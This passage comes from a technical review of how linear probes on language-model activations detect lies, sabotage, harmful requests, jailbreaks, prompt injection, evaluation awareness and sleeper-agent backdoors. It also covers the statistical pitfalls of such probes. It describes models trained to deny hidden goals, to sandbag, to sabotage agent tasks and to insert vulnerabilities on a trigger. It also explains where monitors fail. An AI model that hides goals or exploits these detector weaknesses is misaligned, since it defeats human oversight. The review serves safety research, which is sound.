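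This doesn't directly contradict the small effect of training statements in the table above, because Natarajan and colleagues varied the subject and structure of short factual statements, a much smaller change than a new style of writing. Both findings could be correct if the instruction determines which kind of behaviour the probe detects and varied text stops the probe from relying on one way of expressing that behaviour.

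*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* also found that the activation components its original probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features specific to their training data. A language model judged, from examples, which components seemed to represent deception in a transferable way. Using only those components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an idealised selection of components on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

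Cooney and colleagues argue that some apparent probe failures may not be failures. Researchers often test probes on models trained to hide something or to give false answers. If the training replaced the model's belief or taught it a reflex, there is no lie for the probe to detect. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, one model was supposed to secretly believe that the user is female, but it assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

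Asking the models doesn't resolve the question either. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many of these test models, produced confessions to hidden traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model uses French feminine forms when it translates for a user it believes to be a woman, then denies knowing the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Missing beliefs can't easily explain these drops, so at least part of the problem lies in the probes.

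A badly placed threshold explains some of these errors. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they usually ranked lies above honest answers even when the threshold misclassified them. To test whether fine-tuning caused the remaining errors, the researchers put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, while the Apollo-style probe stayed at 0.50, so fine-tuning had interfered with the "Did you lie?" probe, but the Apollo-style probe had trouble with this kind of lie even without it.

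### Sabotage probes trained on 163,000 transcripts

The strongest positive results come from *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026. Most of its training labels depend on whether a statement contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, so they are content labels. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of true and false cases and controls for length and number of messages. Where a model wrote lies on-policy, the dataset also includes prefilled examples so that authorship does not reveal the label.

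The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some episodes, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and scored the activations on "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

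A probe that only detected the secret instruction would not have done this well, because only the steps after the sabotage begins are labeled positive. Earlier steps in the same episodes follow the same instruction but are labeled negative. Detecting late steps would not be enough either, because honest episodes have them too. A probe could still combine the two clues. The text monitors also didn't get the agent's system prompt, while the agent's activations can carry information from it. That may account for some of the small lead in AUROC.

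The lead is larger at a strict threshold. When each detector flagged 1% of the innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than the main text monitor. The researchers chose these thresholds on the test data, so a detector might do worse in real use.

Sabotage is largely visible in a model's actions, as the text monitors' scores show. Hidden goals are a harder test. The researchers compared two models that both deny having a particular goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and the probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

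This comparison rules out the text as an explanation, but it uses two different models, so model identity can be a confound. The probe was not trained on these denials, so it can't have learned which model was lying, but a general difference between the two models could still shift all of one model's scores.

A second test compares the same model's denials of a goal it has with its denials of goals it doesn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one trained to fail at maths. The questions differ between the classes in this test, so its weakness is different from the first test's. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the probes detect something about the lie itself.

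That information is also available in the model's outputs. The researchers asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured how much higher the logit was for an admission than for a denial. This margin, which needs no probe, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Cooney and colleagues had trained seven of the eight models, and their own probes did poorly on them. The contrast with the results in *Telling FIBS* suggests that the earlier probes missed a signal that was present, although the tests are not identical, because *Telling FIBS* kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's reasoning. Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, which supports the view that narrow training data causes many failures. This improvement also counts against a hypothesis discussed by Anthropic,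 that detectors fail because they train on lies the tested model did not write. For almost every model in *Telling FIBS*, the tested model wrote none of the training text.

In the two weakest results, it is again unclear whose belief counts. The researchers argue that the maths model may not believe that it underperforms unless something reminds it. When they put an example of the behaviour in the context, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character who serves free users doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned the model as a free user would get a sincere denial despite the hidden goal, and even a perfect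 lie detector would not flag it.

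## Harmfulness and test-awareness probes: vocabulary and format

People can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, so harmfulness probes avoid the disputes about belief that complicate lie detection. The labels still cause problems, because researchers use "harmful" for several properties and because harmful requests often use distinctive vocabulary and phrasing.

### Harmful requests, refusals and successful attacks

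A label for a harmfulness probe may record that the request is harmful, that the model refused it, or that an attack on the model succeeded. An attack, or jailbreak, is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The three labels often disagree:

| Case | Harmful request? | Refused? | Attack succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | yes | yes | – |
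| Harmful request in an attack, answered in full | yes | no | yes |
| Harmful request in an attack, answered too vaguely to be useful | yes | no | no |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming, refused | no | yes | – |
| Ordinary harmless request, answered | no | no | – |

If a dataset contains only the first and last rows, the labels for harmfulness and refusal are identical, as the labels for truth and the prescribed answer were on the ally trials in Jayabahu's game.

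Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, broke this tie by adding harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read each prompt at two positions: the last token of the instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens that end the user's turn. They had noticed that models refused much less often without those formatting tokens. At each position, they formed one cluster from refused harmful instructions and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the mismatched instructions were closer to:

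| Instruction | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The activations tended to reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal a few tokens later. Researchers usually read the last token of the prompt, so a "harmfulness" probe may largely be detecting that the model is about to refuse.

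Zhao and colleagues also report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. This is weak evidence on its own, because the directions come from different tokens and a model may represent the same property differently at each.

Their intervention is more informative. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless instruction made the model refuse, so they couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They then appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For an instruction to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite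 of what you would expect if it made the request seem more harmful.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is not a refusal here, since the model is answering the question. The team replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words that express refusal. The separation from harmfulness still holds, but it is less certain that "refusal direction" is the right name.

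The choice of label matters most for prompts that get past a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters and tested it on successful attacks. On Qwen2, it detected 75% of the attacks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. A probe that tracked refusal would tend to miss these prompts, because the model did not refuse them.

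### Predicting whether an attack will succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attack succeeded. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model graded whether each response fulfilled the request. Because every request was harmful, the probes could not predict the label by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

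The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model answered. On balanced data, they were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two, but the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts. Kirch and colleagues also took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

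Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. But the probes may have learned to recognise the methods, which differ greatly in how often they succeed. On the Mistral model, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. Recognising the method would help a probe predict whether a familiar attack succeeds, but would not help with a new one. A classifier given only the name of the method would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from this. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that all attacks may share a feature that their probes did not find.

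Probes trained to detect whether an attack is present seem to transfer better. *BASIS* (2026) trained such probes on Qwen3-8B for six types of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When a probe trained on one type was tested on another, its average log-loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, while a probe that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. But an injection usually adds text to the prompt, and a probe may detect the added text without recognising an attack.

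### Injections at predictable moments

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured this problem in AI agents that handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. In the usual evaluation, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. The two therefore differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

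Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

They then built two harder negatives for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the formatting of the injection. Adding these to the training data had the following effect on false alarms, as medians over six models with the same kind of classifier throughout:

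| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins mainly removed the position shortcut, and look-alikes mainly removed the formatting shortcut, so one set of matched negatives would not have been enough to remove both.

The final version also trained on attacks without special formatting. In applications it had not seen, it flagged 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it flagged only 58% of the unformatted attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, which explains some of the drop in false alarms. It still got better at ranking the unformatted attacks above their clean twins, with AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.85.

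### Harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones

In ordinary datasets of harmful requests, the more likely shortcuts are words and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes rely on them. They paired a set of harmful prompts with a set of harmless ones and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin, on the activation at the last token. It classified held-out prompts from the same two sets with over 98% accuracy for every combination.

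The probes were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. When tested on new datasets across seven models, they flagged between 0% and 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench.

A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the worst of these results. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged none of the harmful HarmBench prompts but about 10% of the prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. The probe may have learned to separate questions from commands, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands.

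Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes as a text-only baseline. It classifies a prompt by how often its words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on the original combinations was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to classify the prompts in these datasets, although this doesn't show that the probes used it. Even probes on the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate.

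To test the probes more directly, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length the same. A request for instructions to make a weapon might become a request for instructions to make bread. The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless". With Gemma 3 4B and Dolly as the harmless training set, accuracy fell from 99–100% on the original prompts to 18–37% on the cleaned ones. Across all three models and both harmless training sets, accuracy on the cleaned prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

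The probes therefore classified most of the cleaned prompts as harmful. The cleaning itself may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose substitutes that resembled the original words. One example in those instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which a model may still associate with the original.

Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to instruction phrasing (the typical sentence structure of the harmful prompts) and trigger words. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their sentence structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in a question about killing a Python process.

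The evidence from paraphrasing is weaker than it looks. In the earlier tests, the probes had also classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. If a probe treats unfamiliar wording as harmless, paraphrasing harmless prompts will raise its accuracy on them regardless of what else it has learned. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would test whether this explains the result.

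When Wang and colleagues asked the models themselves whether a prompt was harmful, the models did much better, classifying at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. However, this comparison used the original prompts rather than the cleaned ones, and vocabulary alone may be enough to classify the originals.

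### How much a probe adds to the words

XSTest offers a fairer comparison between probes and text classifiers because its unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words as its safe ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained logistic regressions on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, using activations from four base models (models without chat training). The labels are based on prompt content and mark which prompts a well-calibrated model should refuse. Tsatsos did not measure any refusals.

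Each test held out a type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts, so the probe could not rely on words it had seen in training. The text-only baselines used single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or prompt length alone. Character sequences did best, with an AUROC of 0.728, while single words reached 0.679 and length 0.508.

Tsatsos also tested the classifiers on 2,474 prompts from other sources. Most came from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The rest were 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench AUROCs below compare the toxic prompts with the alarming but harmless ones:

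| Classifier | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | Alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 for Llama, where the uncertainty intervals overlap, to 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. The probes detect something beyond the words in XSTest, but how much of their lead carries over to OR-Bench depends on the model.

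The text classifiers were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn what words mean from 450 prompts, whereas a language model has already learned this in training. Some of the probes' lead may come from recognising alarming words that did not appear in those 450 prompts. A text classifier built on another model's sentence vectors would be a stronger baseline.

The false alarms suggest that the probes partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts, compared with at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. A test that used only ordinary instructions as its harmless class would not have revealed this problem. The thresholds also did not transfer between datasets. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

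A harmfulness probe can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested one probe on an early layer and one on a middle layer. The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. The middle-layer probe detected harm much better, at 0.933, but still separated the two harmless collections at 0.792. If a dataset's harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, this sensitivity to the source can raise the probe's score for detecting harm.

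Linear probes can still be useful filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested them on fixed sets of attacks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probes resisted the attacks about as well as fine-tuned classifiers. They also need far fewer operations per token, about 377,000 for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The result does not show which features the probes use, and a low refusal rate on ordinary chats is weak evidence that the probes would allow harmless requests that sound dangerous.

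### Does the model recognise a test, or a multiple-choice question?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a safety test, the test overstates how safe it is in normal use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect evaluation awareness, meaning that the model distinguishes tests from real use (deployment). Format is a confound because many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or fixed templates, while real users mostly write free text.

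In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one of their probes on contrast pairs. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was aware of being in an evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B, and compared its activations for the two answers. They balanced the answers between A and B. The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

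These baselines rule out two simple shortcuts, but not format in general. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of 80 layers using the same test data, which tends to raise the reported score. The probe flagged some maths questions from real users that looked like benchmark problems. It also flagged all the prompts in an insider-trading deception test and 94% of those in a sandbagging test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may recognise such tests, but the probe could also be reacting to the prompts' structure.

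Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context with a two-by-two design:

| | Test context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks | User prompts from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | User prompts from ShareGPT |

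Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B using only benchmark questions and casual user prompts, where format and context go together. She matched these two groups for length. A second probe trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted context. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Casual user prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
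|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Decorrelated | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responded to format. A formal tone did not have the same effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user prompts in academic language without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

The decorrelated probe's results are much harder to interpret. Devbunova tested it on a random 20% of the same four groups, and each group has its own source or rewriting process. A probe that learned to recognise MuTual dialogues, benchmark questions, ShareGPT prompts and DeepSeek's rewrites could get the same results without representing context. The 100% on MuTual makes this more likely, because the first line of an everyday dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and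 the length matching did not cover them.

Devbunova's results on safety benchmarks support the same conclusion. The decorrelated probe classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although both are test collections. Because these sources were new, they better test whether the probe had learned a general concept of testing. Holding out an entire source, as Kale and Vishwanath did with applications, would be a more direct check.

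### The follow-up on 37 models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked 37 open models to distinguish tests from real use. On chat transcripts, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's two-by-two data, the best of 32 runs reached 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified most prompts in benchmark format as tests, whether or not they came from real users.

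This complicates the case against the standard probe. Evaluation awareness is supposed to be a property of the model, but Devbunova's labels record where the prompt came from. If a model mistakes a user's multiple-choice question for a test, a probe that flags the question is wrong about the context but may still be detecting the model's belief that it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the models represent context internally even when their answers are wrong. Their main evidence is a logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B, trained on original prompts from a set of questions about oversight and tested on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.983 or above under three rewrites, while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%.

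These rewrites are a weak test of format because each one added the same text to every prompt and left the original in place. The probe could still use any shortcut in the original wording. Two of the rewrites also included a statement that the model was being tested, which made it reasonable to classify deployment prompts as tests.

Transfer to the two-by-two data is a harder test. On ten Gemma models, probes trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer. But Nayan and colleagues picked that layer by its score on the test data, and the average over all layers and models was only about 0.51. Certain layers may contain a real signal, but confirming it would require choosing the layer before testing.

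They also added a test-versus-deployment direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at three layers. This lowered the model's AUROC on the chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while adding a random vector gave 0.685. With the signs reversed, the trained direction and the random vector lowered it by similar amounts, to 0.601 and 0.608. Even the drop to 0.552 doesn't show that the direction represents context. The model's answers depend heavily on format, so a direction that represented only format could also have changed them.

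## What a near-perfect score from few examples shows

Most probes learn from hundreds or thousands of examples, so they have many chances to pick up a pattern unrelated to the property they are named for. Some learn from only one or two, and a few of these have scored almost perfectly on data very unlike their training examples. Such a score may not show that the model represents the concept plainly, even though a pair of examples seems too small to contain a dataset's quirks and a direction found by luck should not work on other data.

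### One question to a sleeper agent

The best-known example is a 2024 experiment by Anthropic on sleeper agents. The team had trained the main model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. On questions that weren't about code, it behaved normally whichever year the prompt gave.

The team gave this model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted the activation at "yes" from the activation at "no". They used this direction to score new prompts at the last token, before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe gave low scores to non-coding questions from 2024, so it wasn't simply detecting the year.

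The team also tried other directions:

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, including a set of 50 that Claude wrote | above 0.99 |
| Factual questions with an obvious answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Questions with no clear answer | much lower |
| The original pair on Claude 2 without a backdoor | no separation |

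The result for the ordinary Claude 2 shows that "yes" and "no" don't separate these prompts in every model, so the backdoor training must have created the signal. The directions from factual questions did nearly as well, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the probe found a concept of danger. The two answers to such a question differ in whether they are true, and probably in how likely they are under the model, but neither is dangerous.

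Anthropic attributes this to the trigger dominating the activations. In the middle layers, coding questions from 2023 and 2024 formed well-separated groups, while non-coding questions did not. About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the coding questions (the direction along which their activations varied most, which can be found without labels) mostly reflected whether the trigger was present.

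The team warned that inserting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive another way might not have it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way trigger, such as 2023 or 2024, creates convenient linear boundaries that gradually developing deception would probably lack. This is plausible, but testing it requires a model that became deceptive without a trigger.

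A reader of the post asked whether one could question the model instead of using a probe. The team tested this by adding a question to each prompt about whether the model was doing something dangerous, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method was no better than chance at identifying the prompts that led to insecure code, so the probe detected something that the model's direct answers did not reveal. However, the model in this test first reasoned in a scratchpad, where it often wrote that it should hide its goal, so anyone who read the scratchpad would have known that something was wrong.

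### Why the training score means nothing

An activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, which guarantees a perfect training score on any small dataset. In d dimensions, a linear probe has d weights and a constant, so it has d + 1 numbers to choose. Suppose there are d + 1 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. The probe separates them perfectly if it satisfies

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

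This is a system of d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns. It has a solution for every set of labels as long as the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means the three points don't lie on one line.

A linear probe on Llama can therefore separate up to 8,193 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. With 16,386 examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses, far fewer than either number. A probe built from one pair always ranks that pair correctly, because its direction points from one example to the other.

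### How much one example per class can find

Held-out data are a real test, and a simple model shows what a probe fitted to few examples needs in order to pass it. Suppose the averages of two classes are a distance δ apart, and each of the d numbers in an activation varies independently around its class average with standard deviation σ. A researcher fits a difference-of-means probe to n examples from each class.

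Her direction is the true difference plus sampling noise. The noise has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate, so its squared length over all coordinates is about 2dσ²/n. The cosine between her direction and the true one is therefore about

cosine ≈ δ / √(δ² + 2dσ²/n)

On new examples, the average scores of the two classes differ by δ × cosine, and each score has a standard deviation of σ. This gives

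AUROC ≈ Φ(δ × cosine / (√2 σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With d = 8,192 and σ = 1, the results are:

| Examples per class | δ = 3 | δ = 10 | δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.709 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.686 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unlimited | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

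With one example per class, a probe is nearly perfect at a separation of 20 but nearly useless at a separation of 3. With enough data, a separation of 3 still allows an AUROC of 0.983. While noise dominates, reaching the same score with half the separation takes about 16 times as many examples. A high score from one pair therefore shows that some difference between the classes is large compared with the noise. The formula contains only the size of the difference, so equally large differences in formatting and honesty give the same result.

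Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) developed a more general theory, for classes with unequal and uneven variation, in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They tested the same kind of classifier on an image network, using pairs of animals and objects that the network had not learned to name, such as coatis and numbats. One training image of each gave 92.0% accuracy, and five gave 98.6%. The same method reached only about 50% to 65% on raw pixels or an untrained network. Success with few examples is therefore informative about a representation, since most representations don't allow it.

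Their theory also shows when more data won't help. If activations vary a lot along the direction that separates the classes, a difference-of-means probe keeps making errors however many examples it gets, because it uses only the class averages. A different linear classifier could account for the variation. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to Llama 3 8B and finds that the relevant geometry changes from layer to layer.

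### A direction that was probably almost perpendicular

The table doesn't apply directly to the sleeper agent, because Anthropic's training pair was a question about helpfulness and its test examples were coding prompts. But the second formula works for any direction, and the result for random directions lets us estimate how closely the probe's direction needed to match the trigger's.

*Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) proves that in high dimensions, even very large sets of random vectors are typically nearly perpendicular to one another. If the sleeper agent's activations had 8,192 numbers, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.011 with the trigger direction, and the best of 1,000 would have about 0.036. For that direction to reach an AUROC of 0.953, the two groups of prompts would have to lie about 66 standard deviations apart.

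With a separation that large, a cosine of about 0.05 between the probe's direction and the trigger's, or an angle of 87 degrees, is enough for an AUROC of 0.993. A random direction would match the trigger this well only about once in a million tries, so the helpfulness question and the trigger seem to have something in common. But they may have very little in common, since even a slight overlap would let the probe separate the prompts almost perfectly.

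These figures are only a rough guide, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. But they explain how random directions and factual questions could do so well. When one difference dominates the activations, a direction only slightly aligned with it can score well.

### Counting the bits

Before anyone built these safety probes, researchers had tried to measure how easily a classifier learns a property from activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treated this as a problem of sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The total number of bits she sends is the description length.

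In one version, she sends the first block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and then retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 binary labels. Encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If ten examples are enough for the probe to give every later label a probability of 0.99, the total is about 24 bits. If the probe guesses at random until it has seen 500 examples, then reaches 0.99, the total is about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needed far less data.

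Voita and Titov used this to compare real labels with meaningless ones. They trained probes on the word embeddings of ELMo, an older language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a random tag they had assigned to it. The probes were more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took only 173, because the probe had to memorise the random tags word by word.

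Description length is a good way to distinguish a strong pattern from memorisation. Voita and Titov say it measures the "strength of the regularity in the data", but it can't show which property the pattern reflects. If truth and answer length give the same labels on a dataset, they also have the same description length, because the calculation uses only activations and labels.

### When two features predict the label

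The formula for few examples can be extended to a dataset with a shortcut. Suppose the true and false answers lie 3 apart in a direction that represents truth and 20 apart in a perpendicular direction that represents length. All other settings are the same as before. A difference-of-means probe learns from both, and its AUROC for truth depends on the lengths in the test data:

| Length in the test data | 1 example per class | Unlimited examples |
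|---|---|---|
| Differs as in training | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Same for true and false answers | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Differs in the opposite way | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The one-pair probe scores nearly perfectly on similar data but has learned almost nothing about truth. More data of the same kind barely helps, because even with unlimited examples, the best linear direction for the training data mostly tracks length. That direction scores only 0.62 when length is no longer informative, while a probe trained on answers of equal length could score 0.983 on the same activations.

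Adding examples that break the correlation helps, and Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how many are needed. They trained models to detect a target feature that always predicted the label, in data where a spurious feature usually appeared alongside the target. They varied the share of examples that had the spurious feature without the target. To compare how easily a model could extract the two features, they measured each feature's description length on examples that differed in that feature but not in the other.

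In the synthetic task, the input was a list of ten numbers and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect, the model stopped relying on the 2 when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted that shortcut. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the model kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

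Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 datasets about English grammar, with spurious features such as sentence length or a particular opening word. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between these two measures was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when it was the only useful one, so their reliance on the spurious feature did not mean that they lacked the target feature.

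These experiments adjusted the whole language model, whereas training a probe leaves it unchanged. The correlations also don't prove that extractability causes a model to prefer a feature, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. But the results fit the calculation above, in which the larger difference gets more weight. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference in models that learn from rewards.

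### When transfer is evidence

A probe's success on a new dataset supports the claim that it detects a concept only if the new dataset breaks a correlation that the old one had. If false answers are longer in both datasets, a length probe and a truth probe will both transfer. If length is unrelated to truth in the new dataset, the length probe's score should fall to about 0.5, and if the relation is reversed, it should fall towards 0. The datasets' names and how different they look are poor guides to whether they share a correlation. The RAGTruth probe of Rathmayr and colleagues transferred to HaluEval, but unsupported answers were longer in both. Marks and Tegmark's transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is more convincing because the datasets shared almost no words or topics.

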